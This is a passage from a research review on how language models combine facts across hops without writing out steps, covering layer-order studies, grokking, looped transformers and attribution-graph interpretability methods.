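The ordered account suggests one reason models fail. If the model finds John Lennon too late, the remaining layers may not contain the fact about his wife. *DiscoLoop* (2026) calls this "depth-local storage", because a later layer can't use a fact stored in an early one.

Biran and colleagues tested the idea with back-patching. They saved a hidden state from a later layer, ran the same prompt again, and put the state into an earlier layer at the same token. For example, the state from layer 15 might replace the one in layer 5, so that it passes through layers 6 to 15 a second time. They tried this on questions that a model had answered incorrectly even though it could recall both facts. Back-patching corrected between 32% and 66% of these answers, depending on the model and the token.

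These figures are less impressive than they sound, because a question counted as repaired if any pair of layers gave the right answer, and a model with 32 layers has 496 pairs. Nobody knows in advance which pair to use, and Biran and colleagues say that back-patching is not yet a practical way to answer questions. Ghandeharioun and colleagues had already tried a similar repair on 46 questions in Vicuna 13B. It raised accuracy from 20% to 50%, but they also counted a question as correct if any combination of layers worked.

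Back-patching shows that many of these failures are not due to missing knowledge, since the same weights can produce the answer when a hidden state from a later layer is copied into an earlier one. It is less clear whether the models failed because they resolved the bridge entity too late. The bridge entity appeared later in failed cases than in successful ones in four of the six models, but slightly earlier in the other two.

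### Many candidates at once

When a model is asked for the first letter of the colour of a banana, it may represent more than one colour. Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024), in *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, found that Llama 2 13B's middle layers gave high scores to several colours, including yellow, brown and green, and that later layers raised the scores of the matching letters.

Shalev and colleagues tested four models on 6,547 questions about celebrities' birthplaces, such as what the calling code is in the country where someone was born. From about two-thirds of the way through the network, a linear formula based on the scores of 117 possible countries predicted more than half of the variation in the scores of the final answers. The pattern also appeared for invented people, about whom the models had no facts to recall.

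On this account, the model processes many possible bridge entities in parallel but still resolves countries before calling codes. However, the evidence is only correlational, and the questions come from the celebrity dataset, where most questions can be answered through shortcuts.

Liu and colleagues challenge the order itself. They tested GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on MQuAKE, a set of questions with up to four hops that other researchers built for testing edited facts. Using Patchscopes on questions where the models got the full chain and every single hop right, they found cases where the final answer became readable before the first bridge entity. They call this layer-order inversion. These are the average first layers, with the bridge entity read at the last token of the starting entity and the answer at the end of the question:

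| Hops | GPT-J: first bridge entity | GPT-J: answer | Llama 3: first bridge entity | Llama 3: answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4.35 | 8.38 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| 3 | 3.60 | 5.05 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| 4 | 5.37 | 9.47 | 5.61 | 4.24 |

By this measure, only Llama 3 on four-hop questions shows an inversion. Liu and colleagues say they saw none on two-hop questions, which helps explain why earlier studies missed it, but this is true only of the averages. The answer came first in 37% of the 258 two-hop questions where Patchscopes could read both entities in Llama 3. The share rose to 46% for three hops and 70% for four.

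To explain this, they propose a recall-and-extract account, which extends the one that Geva and colleagues gave for single facts. Early MLP blocks recall facts from several points along the chain. Tokens near the end of the question have more context, so they can prompt the model to recall the answer directly, without the bridge entities. Attention in deeper layers then extracts the information that fits the question. The probability of an answer is a sum over the possible routes to it:

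P(answer) = Σ P(route) × P(answer | route)

Suppose that the full chain gets 60% of the weight and gives "Austin" a probability of 0.9, while a direct association gets the other 40% and gives it 0.5. The combined probability of "Austin" is then 0.54 + 0.20 = 0.74. In this picture, hop-by-hop reasoning is one of several routes to the answer, and it may be the dominant one for many two-hop questions.

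### What an early reading could mean

Patchscopes might read "Austin" from layer 4 at the end of the Dallas question even if the model had not worked out the answer by then. The saved state might contain only "Dallas" and "capital", and the layers it passes through in the second prompt could turn these into "Austin". The hops would then have taken place during the readout, and layer 4 would only be the earliest layer from which the model could produce the answer.

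A check for the bridge entity can also give a false positive. A description of Dallas will probably mention Texas, so searching the output for "Texas" would find it even if the hidden state represented only Dallas. In Liu and colleagues' two-hop results for Llama 3, the starting entity, the bridge entity and the answer all became readable at the starting entity's last token at about the same depth, around layer 5. That could be broad recall, or it could be a model describing the starting entity and mentioning related things.

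Early layers can also produce the right answer by chance. Given a state with little usable content, the model may write about a common country or city, which is sometimes correct. Looking for the first layer where the answer appears makes this worse, because a single accidental match counts. If each layer independently had a 2% chance of an accidental match, the chance of at least one in ten layers would be about 18%.

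To address this problem, Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis after discarding the outputs least similar to the question. On four-hop questions in Llama 3, the answer's lead over the first bridge entity shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.8 with one strict filter and 0.2 with another. On three-hop questions, the answer had become readable at the starting entity around layer 2.6, earlier than the layer at which Vicuna resolved Diana's identity. With the first filter, this moved to layer 6.8, so at least some of the early readings were probably noise.

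The inversion might also be real and come from a shortcut, such as a memorised link from Dallas to Austin. Liu and colleagues required the models to know each individual fact, but that doesn't rule out shortcuts. They treat shortcuts as cases where the model relies on early recall of the answer.

Noise alone doesn't easily explain why inversions become more common with each extra hop, unless Patchscopes is also more likely to produce the answers to longer questions by chance. A useful control would measure how early and how often Patchscopes produces a wrong answer of the same type, such as Houston. If Houston appears as early and as often as Austin, the early readings are little evidence that the model has already resolved the answer.

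### What the interventions settle

Liu and colleagues tested whether early recall affects the answer by running each question normally but replacing one internal activation with its counterpart from a run with noise added to the starting entity. In GPT-J, replacing an early-layer activation at the last few tokens lowered the probability of the right answer more than replacing one at the starting entity, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, replacements at the last few tokens had much less effect than replacements at the starting entity.

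These results don't match the Patchscopes readings very well. Llama 3's four-hop answers appeared before the first bridge entity on average, yet it depended less than GPT-J on the early states at the end of the question. GPT-J showed no inversion in the table. So information near the end of the question can affect the answer early on, at least in GPT-J, but the experiment doesn't show that this information is the early "Austin" found with Patchscopes.

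Back-patching can't distinguish between the accounts either, because both predict that it will repair some failures. Biran and colleagues say it gives the model more layers in which to complete the second hop, while Liu and colleagues say it strengthens early recall of the answer.

A test by Khandelwal and Pavlick gives more direct evidence that the bridge entity matters. They took a hidden state from a run in which Llama 3 3B was translating one word's opposite into German, and put it into a run in which the model was translating another word's opposite into Spanish. If the first word is "hot" and the second is "fast", the patch should make the model favour the Spanish word for "cold". On average, the patch raised the score of such Spanish answers. It also raised the score of the German translation, so the state contained more than the intermediate result.

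Such effects were clearer where the logit lens had detected an intermediate result, but often it detected none. When the model went from a film to its director's year of birth, the lens almost never showed a trace of the director, even when the model answered correctly. Across all the tasks, 82% of examples had either a strong trace or almost none. That fits the use of several routes better than one fixed procedure, although where a trace is missing, the lens may only have failed to detect the intermediate result.

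The ordered account explains long chains less well. If each hop depends on the result of the one before, four hops should need more layers than two. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested this in Llama 3.1 models by skipping layers and measuring the effect on later computations. They found no sign that MQuAKE questions with more hops used deeper layers, and the second half of the network mostly refined its prediction of the next word. These results are consistent with broad recall, but shortcuts on the longer questions would also produce them.

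There is therefore good evidence that models sometimes compute a bridge entity and use it to reach the answer, and that they don't do so for every question. The evidence that they compute the final answer before the bridge entity is much weaker.

These findings come from fairly small, old models. GPT-J dates from 2021, Llama 2 from 2023 and Llama 3 from 2024. The largest model in these experiments has 70 billion weights, and Liu and colleagues lacked the computing power to test one of that size. GPT-6 Astra, which combines facts much better, may resolve the hops differently. Its looped design also complicates the question, because an early layer can perform a late step on a second pass. Researchers would have to record both the pass and the layer that each state came from.

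## Why does a model that knows both facts often fail to combine them?

The clearest demonstration of this failure comes from *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, which fine-tuned four chat models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on facts about invented people, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. No earlier text linked Russ to Showing, so a model would have to combine the two facts to name the birthplace of Russ's spouse without writing out any steps.

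For 450 of the 693 pairs, the training data also included the combined question and its answer, which gave the models many examples of what to do. For the other 243, it included only the single facts, each in 30 wordings. All four models learned the single facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. In the two models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect, the right city was on average no more likely than a city taken from another question.

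The researchers then tried to fix this. A model can't use the second fact if it is stored in an earlier layer than the first. But if facts were stored in random layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order, and accuracy should be around 50%. The researchers forced the right order in Llama by training only layers 0–12 on the first facts and only layers 12–24 on the second, but accuracy stayed at chance. They also trained Llama to represent Hay internally at the end of "Russ's spouse". It learned to do this for the people in the training questions, but not for anyone else.

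Llama did better, getting some questions right, when both facts were in the same training document or when both were in the prompt among ten unrelated pairs. The same-document result is weak evidence of reasoning, because the model can learn a direct link between Russ and Showing from a document that mentions one and then the other.

A test with one real fact is more convincing. The researchers taught Llama that the favourite programming language of a fictional person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, is Scala, then asked about the creator of that person's favourite language. Llama could have learned in its ordinary training that Martin Odersky created Scala. Across 17 sets of facts, it answered about 20% of the combined questions correctly. It knew the real fact only about 65% of the time, so it combined the two facts in roughly 30% of the cases where it could have.

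The researchers warn that tests on real facts can overstate models' abilities, because models can use shortcuts, while tests on invented facts can understate them. The Scala result shows that it would be a mistake to conclude from the first experiment alone that models can't combine facts silently, and that reading their written reasoning is therefore a reliable way to oversee them.

The researchers don't explain why one real fact makes such a difference. However, experiments on small models trained from scratch suggest that a model learns to use a fact as a second hop only when it is trained on examples that use the fact that way.

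### Learning to chain long after learning the facts

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an eight-layer transformer on an artificial knowledge graph with 2,000 entities and 20 facts about each. They set aside 5% of these 40,000 facts, which appeared in the training data only as single facts. They built two-hop chains from the other 38,000 and included about 273,600 of these chains in the training data, or 7.2 per fact.

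After 14,000 training steps, the model had fitted the training data almost perfectly, but its accuracy on new chains built from the same 38,000 facts had not risen above 9.2%. Wang and colleagues kept training for about 50 times as long, and accuracy on these chains approached 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. Accuracy on chains built from the facts Wang's team had set aside was still zero after 2 million steps.

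One proposed explanation for the delay is that following the chains takes less storage than memorising them. A model that memorises everything has to store 40,000 facts and 273,600 chains, or 313,600 items in total. A model that follows the chains stores at most 80,000 items, because it needs at most two copies of each fact, one in the lower layers for the first hop and one in the upper layers for the second. Memorising is quicker to learn, but training also penalises large weights, which slowly favours the solution that stores less.

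If this is right, more chains per fact should speed up the change, and they did. With 18 chains per fact, the model reached 96.7% on new chains before it finished fitting the training data. Adding entities while keeping 9 chains per fact did not have this effect.

Real text may have far fewer chains than this kind of generalisation needs. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* puts the threshold at about 5.4 chains per fact and cites an estimate of only 0.5 for a well-known set of multi-hop questions based on Wikipedia. The fine-tuning on Russ and Hay also used one chain for every two facts, which the researchers acknowledge may have been too few.

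The storage account also explains the accuracy of zero. Storing a second copy of a fact in the upper layers helps the model during training only if that fact appears as a second hop. The facts that Wang and colleagues held out never appeared as second hops, so the upper layers contained no copy of them.

### Only the second hop's history matters

In the chains that failed, the model had seen each fact only on its own. To find out which fact caused the failure, *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) also tested chains that mixed the two kinds of fact. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* repeated the test and looked for the mechanism.

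Suppose a model learns four facts:

- Ann's teacher is Ben. (Also used in training chains)
- Cal's teacher is Ben. (Only seen alone)
- Ben's doctor is Dee. (Also used in training chains)
- Ben's landlord is Eve. (Only seen alone)

These make four two-hop questions, none of which is in the training data. The papers label each type with one letter per hop, I (in-distribution) if training chains used the fact and O (out-of-distribution) if they didn't. The last column gives the results from *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*.

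| Question | Answer | First fact | Second fact | Type | Accuracy after long training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is Ann's teacher's doctor? | Dee | In chains | In chains | II | 100% |
| Who is Cal's teacher's doctor? | Dee | Alone | In chains | OI | Over 80%, but much later |
| Who is Ann's teacher's landlord? | Eve | In chains | Alone | IO | Almost 0% |
| Who is Cal's teacher's landlord? | Eve | Alone | Alone | OO | Almost 0% |

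The model can answer "Who is Ben's landlord?" perfectly and still fail the last two questions. The history of the first fact affects only how long the model takes to learn.

Seeing a fact in the first position of a chain wasn't enough for the model to use it in the second, either. Ye and colleagues removed some facts from the second position in every training chain but left them in the first. In the example, the model might see a question about Ben's doctor's car, but never one about the doctor of somebody's teacher where that teacher is Ben. It then failed whenever Ben's doctor was the second hop, while its other answers were unaffected. A model trained only on chains, without any single facts, still learned to answer new chains of type II, although it took longer. So stating a fact on its own was neither enough to make it usable as a second hop nor always necessary.

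The tests on Russ and Hay were of the hardest type, OO, because no training chain used either fact. In the Scala test, the second fact was real. Ordinary text often describes a programming language without naming it and then gives information about its creator, so Llama's training data probably already included examples of this kind of second hop. That would explain the better result, but the experiment didn't test this explanation.

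It would also fit the large gap that Yang and colleagues found between chains that link facts through a country and chains that link them through a year, because ordinary text gives models far more practice with countries.

### Why knowing the answer doesn't teach the upper layers to find it

When the model answers "Who is Ben's landlord?", its lower layers look up Eve, and its upper layers only have to turn the representation of Eve into the right word. When the question is "Who is Ann's teacher's landlord?", the lower layers find that the teacher is Ben. The upper layers then receive Ben and "landlord" and have to look up Eve. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, training on single facts never makes the upper layers look up a fact, so they learn only to output the entity they receive.

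The first part of the evidence shows that the lower layers learn to identify the person who links the two facts. The researchers took the model's internal state for Ben after "Cal's teacher" and put it into a question that began with "Ann's teacher", who is also Ben. If the model still gives the right answer, the two states are interchangeable. Early in training, they mostly weren't. States from facts used in chains became interchangeable first, as accuracy on type II questions rose, and states from facts seen only alone followed as accuracy on type OI questions rose. When the researchers replaced the state with noise, accuracy fell, so the model was using it. By the end of training, the model could find Ben in a usable form whether the first fact had been used in chains or seen only alone.

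They then found that one matrix could reproduce almost everything that happened between layer 5 and the output for single facts, but not for two-hop questions. This is what one would expect if the answer to a single-fact question were already there by layer 5. They also blocked attention in layers 6 to 8 so that the last token couldn't receive information from the position holding the entity it needed. This barely affected answers about single facts but cut accuracy on two-hop questions to nearly zero.

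A training experiment gives better evidence that missing practice causes the failure than these measurements, which show where the lookups happen. The researchers trained only layers 6 to 8 of the finished model on the facts it had seen in isolation. They fed in the internal states that the model produces for "Ben" and "landlord" in the middle of a chain, instead of the words themselves. Accuracy on types IO and OO rose substantially, even though the extra training contained no chains built from these facts.

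This also suggests why putting the facts in the right layers didn't help Llama with Russ and Hay. The upper layers learned Hay's birthplace from sentences containing the word "Hay". In the combined question, they would have had to recognise Hay from whatever the lower layers produced after "Russ's spouse". *Lessons* itself speculates that a representation suited to producing a name might not be suited to looking something up. Written reasoning avoids the problem because the model writes "Hay" and then reads it back in as an ordinary word.

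### What each extra hop costs

Even when training includes the right kind of chains, a model needs many more examples to learn longer ones. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained 12-layer GPT-2-style models on facts about 500 people and 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "manager". The questions started from 100 of these people. This table gives the smallest number of training questions they tried that brought accuracy on new questions above 80%.

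| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of possible questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

The model's accuracy on four-hop questions jumped from 6.3% with 1 million training questions to 100% with 2 million. Yao and colleagues say the training data needed grows exponentially with the number of hops. That claim rests on only three points, and they tried only one amount of data for two hops, but a smaller dataset showed the same pattern, with 4,000, 20,000 and 80,000 questions needed as hops increased. The share of possible questions that the model needs falls with each hop, so it isn't simply memorising them.

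The number of training questions a model needs depends mainly on the number of possible combinations of relations. With 20 possible relations at each hop, there are 400 combinations for two hops and 160,000 for four. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation at each of the first two hops, 20,000 questions were enough for four hops as well.

The order of training also matters. When the model learned two-hop questions first, then three-hop and then four-hop ones, it needed only 100,000 four-hop questions, plus 132,000 shorter ones. Mixing the same questions from the start helped much less. Training in stages lets the model build each new lookup on earlier ones instead of learning all four at once.

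Longer chains also need more layers. On the smaller dataset, the models needed three layers to get above 90% on two-hop questions, four layers for three hops and five for four. In the 12-layer model, activation patching showed the hops occurring in order across the layers. Changing the first bridge entity had the most effect in layer 1, changing the second had the most effect in layers 2 and 3, and later entities mattered in later layers. This is clearer evidence for hop-by-hop processing than researchers have found in large pretrained models, but these small models weren't trained on ordinary text, where they could have learned shortcuts.

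### What mathematics says about depth

Yao and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the number of layers:

L ≥ k / (8 × p × d × H)

Here L is the number of layers, k the number of hops, p the number of bits in each number the model uses, d the length of its vectors and H the number of attention heads per layer.

The proof works by counting how much information can reach the end of the question. In "Who is the landlord of the teacher of Ann? Answer:", the relations come before "Ann", so the model's states for those words can't depend on who the question is about. The last four tokens have to get a description of how to go from Ann to the answer from those states. Each head in each layer can deliver one vector to each of these tokens, so they can receive at most 4 × L × p × d × H bits. Yao and colleagues construct two relations that can be combined over k hops to give at least 1.5ᵏ different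 results. Distinguishing that many results takes more than k/2 bits, so 4 × L × p × d × H must be more than k/2, which rearranges to the formula.

This limit is extremely loose for real models. GPT-2 small has vectors of length 768 and 12 heads per layer. With 16-bit numbers, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the formula doesn't require a second layer until a chain has more than that many hops. The theorem shows that depth must eventually grow in proportion to the number of hops if nothing else about the model changes, but it doesn't explain why four hops took five layers in the experiment.

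The theorem also assumes that where the model attends doesn't depend on the starting entity. Yao and colleagues think that dropping this assumption wouldn't make the task easier, but they can't prove it. The theorem covers only the worst case, and some relations allow shortcuts. With "+3" and "+1" on a circle of ten digits, for example, a model can add up the steps and apply the total once, without working out any digit in between.

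Other theorems make different trade-offs, as Yao and colleagues explain. Chen, Peng and Wu proved a similar limit in 2024 without restricting attention, but for a harder task in which each step takes an extra input. Nobody had shown that this limit also holds for ordinary chains of facts. Other researchers have proved limits on combining functions in a single layer, but those results don't show how many layers would be enough.

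A more general result assumes that two classes of circuits, TC⁰ and NC¹, are different, which is a standard but unproven conjecture in complexity theory. If the conjecture is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can follow chains of every length for all sets of relations. For instance, such a transformer would fail to track five objects through a long enough series of certain reorderings. The result doesn't show how long the series would have to be.

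All these limits apply to a single forward pass, not to written reasoning. None of them explains the failures on Ann's teacher's landlord, because a model that answers thousands of other two-hop questions has enough layers for two hops. It fails because it can't retrieve the second fact at the point in the forward pass where that fact is needed.

### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth transformer, runs the same layers more than once before producing a token. Raschka, who writes about language model architectures, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026. It runs its 22 layers twice, which takes about as much computation as a model with 44 separate layers but needs only half as many layer weights.

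Looped models have an advantage on chains of facts because the second pass uses the same weights as the first. A looped model can identify Ben on the first pass and retrieve "Ben's landlord is Eve" on the second, whereas a standard model needs a second copy of that fact in its upper layers. Back-patching does something similar by manually moving a late state into an early layer, but a looped model does this throughout training.

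Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues tested this in *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), using four layers and the same sort of data as Wang and colleagues. The model learned to answer type OO questions with two or more passes through the layers, but never with one. It needed about 2,000 rounds through the training data with four passes and 7,000 with two. A standard model with eight separate layers, which does as much computation as two passes through four, stayed at zero accuracy. So the improvement came from reusing the layers rather than from extra depth alone.

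Looping also helped with longer chains. Kohli and colleagues trained models on two-hop questions first and added another hop each time accuracy reached 95%. A model that used eight passes in training learned chains of up to 16 hops, and could follow up to 24 when run for more passes. But extra passes eventually made its answers worse, which the researchers call overthinking. The model's confidence in the right answer peaked and then declined as the passes continued.

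These models didn't need exponentially more data. Each extra hop came with only 15,000 new questions, although their graph allows 2 billion billion different 16-hop questions. One model took more than 1.3 million training steps to learn chains of up to four hops, then reached 19 hops with very few more steps, apparently because it had learned a procedure it could repeat. The graph, the model and the training schedule all differed from those of Yao and colleagues, so it isn't clear which difference removed the need for exponentially more data, but that need doesn't seem to be unavoidable.

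In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, a looped version of the eight-layer model scored 97% on type IO questions. For type OO, the paper reports 84% in its main results but about 60% in an appendix. On real facts from Wikidata, looped models scored 62% to 66% on type OO. These are large improvements from almost zero, but a database would answer every question correctly.

### Why looping isn't always enough

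*DiscoLoop* used a harder test, with two knowledge graphs that had the same relations but no entities in common. An ordinary looped transformer was trained on single facts from both graphs but on chains of facts from only one. It scored 71.1% on new chains from that graph and 8.3% on chains from the other.

The researchers blame the poor result on the stricter separation between the graphs. The number of chains may also have mattered, since their training data had two chains per fact in the first graph, compared with 7.2 in Kohli and colleagues' experiments.

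The looped model did find the bridge entity. After the first pass, the logit lens gave the right entity a probability of almost 1 in both graphs. But the internal state that went into the second pass was not much like the vector the model uses when it reads that entity's name. Their cosine similarity was only about 0.3, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction and 0 means that they are unrelated.

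To test whether this was the problem, the researchers changed the state between the two passes without retraining the model. They mixed in the vector for the name of the most probable entity. Mixing in 10% of the name vector raised accuracy on the second graph from 8.3% to 25.9%. With around 50%, accuracy on both graphs was close to 100%. This is strong evidence that the model had both facts but was failing to pass the entity from the first to the second.

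The DiscoLoop design builds this correction into the model. After each pass except the last, it adds an average of the vectors for all the words in the vocabulary, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each word. If nearly all the probability is on "Ben", this is almost the same as giving the model the word "Ben" as input. This resembles a one-word chain of thought that never appears as text. DiscoLoop reached near-perfect accuracy on both graphs, and about 95% on the second when the researchers wrote the facts and questions as English sentences.

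It is less clear how much this would help a full language model. Among three models with 440 million weights trained on ordinary text and mathematics, DiscoLoop averaged 50.5% on seven standard benchmarks, compared with 49.3% for an ordinary looped model. The gain is small, and the benchmarks weren't designed to test whether a model can combine separate facts.

### Does looping explain GPT-6 Astra?

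It might, but the evidence is thin. About two days before OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, the news site The Information reported, based on inside sources, that the model has a looped design. OpenAI hadn't officially confirmed this when Raschka wrote about it soon after the release, but Raschka thinks the report is probably right.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". That depth limits how many steps Astra can take in a row before it writes a token. His statement doesn't confirm that Astra loops, because it would also be true of a standard model with more layers. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* guesses from his statement that Astra makes three or four passes, but OpenAI hasn't published the number of layers or passes.

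The case for looping is that Astra is far better than GPT-5.6 Sol at combining facts without written steps, which is what looping improved in the small models. Pachocki's statement doesn't count against this. A model that runs its 32 layers twice is no deeper than one with 64 separate layers, but it can use every fact in its weights on both passes.

However, better training could improve a model's ability to combine facts without any change in design. Earlier models improved a lot between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the experiments on second hops show that changing only the training data can move results from 0% to 100%. Raschka attributes Astra's general performance mainly to better training methods and data. *SMELT*, a September 2026 paper that Raschka describes, estimates that looped models need about 7% to 18% less training computation than standard models to predict text equally well.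 This saving is useful but modest, although looping could help more with combining facts than with the average task.

The only good way to settle this would be to compare Astra with an otherwise identical model that doesn't loop, and nobody outside OpenAI can do that. It would also help to know whether the number of passes is fixed. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has pointed out that Pachocki's statement is consistent with OpenAI keeping the number low for now but being able to raise it easily. In the experiments by Kohli and colleagues, extra passes let a trained model follow longer chains without further training, at least until overthinking set in.

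## Can the unspoken intermediate step be read and shown to matter?

Researchers can often read the intermediate step and show that it matters, at least when they already know what the step should be. If a model gets from Dallas to Austin through Texas, they should be able to find a representation of Texas inside it, and replacing that representation with one of another state should change the answer to that state's capital. Both tests are necessary because a model can contain information it doesn't use, and an intervention can change an answer just by disrupting the model.

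### Building an attribution graph

The neurons in an MLP block are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to many unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues avoided this problem by building a more readable substitute for the network and tracing how it reached the answer. They took the method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, and it has six steps:

1. **Replace the MLP blocks.** The researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, which reads the input to each MLP block and predicts the output of that block and the later ones. Its units are called features. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million of them, but training keeps nearly all of them inactive at any given moment.
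2. **Label the features.** They look at passages of text that activate a feature. If the passages are all about Texas, they label it "Texas".
3. **Fill the gaps.** The transcoder's predictions are never perfect, so they add the difference between its output and the real output as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They also copy the attention weights from the original run and hold them fixed.
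4. **Trace the influence.** With those parts fixed, one feature's contribution to another is its activation multiplied by a constant. If a Texas feature has an activation of 4 and its link to a "say Austin" feature has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 2.
5. **Prune the graph.** They remove features and links that contribute little to the answer.
6. **Group the features.** They combine features with related meanings and similar roles into "supernodes", such as one for Texas.

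The result is an attribution graph for one prompt. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* distinguishes a full replacement model, which uses only the transcoder's predictions, from a local one, which adds the errors back. The local model matches the original on the prompt, but this doesn't show that the readable features explain everything, because the error nodes make up for whatever the features miss.

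### The Dallas graph

For "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph included these routes:

```
Dallas  → Texas         → say Austin → "Austin"
capital → say a capital → say Austin → "Austin"
Dallas                  → say Austin → "Austin"
```

The first two routes together make up the two-hop inference. The third links Dallas directly to Austin, as a memorised association would.

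The graph describes the substitute, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, the "say a capital" features barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "capital" features, the "say a capital" features became less active and the Texas features barely changed. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model continued with something other than a capital.

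Swapping Texas for California was a more specific test, and it made the model answer "Sacramento". Many kinds of damage could stop a model from saying "Austin", but very few would make it name the capital of the state the researchers chose. They also tried replacements that weren't US states, and some of these needed a stronger intervention to change the answer.

The swap shows that the route through Texas can determine the answer, but not how much that route contributes in an ordinary run, because the researchers chose how strongly to suppress Texas and activate California. Without that intervention, the direct link from Dallas may also contribute to the answer.

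### What the substitute can get wrong

The direct link could also be partly an artefact of the transcoder. Researchers tested this on a tiny network they had built by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the two inputs is true. The first layer computes the two XORs, and the second combines them. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the network's outputs perfectly on all 16 possible inputs, but it had no active features in the second layer, so its graph would show a single step from the inputs to the answer. Cutting the connection between the layers stopped the real network from working, which showed that it did use two steps.

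Training causes this error by rewarding the transcoder for using few features. It therefore favors a single early feature that writes to several later layers over a chain of features, even if the network itself uses a chain. Transcoders that write only to their own layer found both steps.

The same researchers compared the two kinds of transcoder on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The cross-layer kind attributed nearly all of the influence on the answer to the first two layers, while the other kind spread it fairly evenly. Nobody knows which is more accurate, because Gemma's actual mechanism is unknown. But if cross-layer transcoders tend to skip steps, a graph could make a shortcut look stronger than it is and a two-hop route look weaker.

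Lindsey and colleagues also warn of the opposite error, mechanistic unfaithfulness. A chain of links in the graph may not exist in the real model, even if each feature is easy to interpret. Some of their interventions hold earlier layers at chosen values, which guarantees that certain features will respond as the graph predicts. They therefore treat changes in the model's answer as the most important evidence.

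Because attention is held fixed, the graph also cannot show why the model attended to Dallas, though it can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the prompt.

Despite these problems, the main finding isn't limited to one model. *ADAG* (2026) reports that a separate analysis of Llama 3.1 8B found very similar circuitry, with the model recalling the state first and then its capital. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe several re-implementations of attribution graphs for open models, including one that EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built independently of Anthropic.

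### Grouping features automatically

Labelling and grouping the features in one graph by hand can take an hour or two. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used GPT-5 mini instead. GPT-5 mini described each feature from five passages that activated the feature and the words the feature made more or less likely, then sorted the descriptions into groups. This cost about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a large one.

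They tested the pipeline on 100 two-hop questions about capitals, using Gemma 2 2B. The bridge entity was a US state in half the questions and a country in the other half. The pipeline found a group of features for the bridge entity in 97 cases. In two of the other three, the right features were in the graph but GPT-5 mini had not grouped them, and in the third they weren't in the pruned graph.

The correct answer became less likely when they set the strength of one of these groups to zero, and more likely when they doubled it. This happened whether or not Gemma had originally answered correctly. So finding Texas in the graph doesn't guarantee that the model will answer Austin, but it does suggest that Texas makes that answer more likely.

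The 97% figure needs some caution because GPT-5 mini was given the question and Gemma's three most likely answers. It can presumably recall that Dallas is in Texas, so it could make a good guess at which group to look for. The steering results make it unlikely that the groups only seemed meaningful because of their labels. On arithmetic questions, though, the labels were too coarse to capture structure that researchers already knew about.

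Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, used the same model but grouped features with fixed rules, based on how each one responded to several related prompts. One feature seemed to respond to the word "is" in the Dallas prompt. In other prompts it also responded to "the" and "as", always just before "capital", so the rules labelled it "Say (capital)".

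They then tried to change one state's answer into another's for all 2,450 ordered pairs of states, and ran similar tests on three other kinds of question. As a control, they changed the same number of randomly chosen features in the same layers.

| Question | Labelled features gave the intended new answer | Random features did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capital of the state containing a city | 72.8% | 0.7% |
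| Author of the book a character appears in | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The results for states and books are strong, but not all of them concern the intermediate step. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried changing the features for the city, the state, the capital and every combination of these, and counted a success if any of them worked. Changing the features for the capital can alter the answer without involving the state. They also searched for a strength of change that worked, although they did the same for the random features.

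Automatic grouping worked about as well as human labeling. In a test where every swap was meant to produce the answer Austin, swaps succeeded for 40 of the 49 other states with automatic groups, and for 38 when the Texas, Dallas and Austin groups came from human labels.

Losing the original answer is weak evidence. In three of the four kinds of question, the random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled features did, but they rarely produced the intended new answer.

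### The Jacobian lens

Attribution graphs require a trained transcoder and a separate analysis for each prompt. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) developed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which takes less computation. It needs one matrix per layer, which researchers calculate once and can then use on any prompt.

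The logit lens reads a middle layer as if it were the last one. This often fails because later layers change how the model represents things. The Jacobian lens first applies a matrix J that approximates what the remaining layers usually do:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)
lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ · h))

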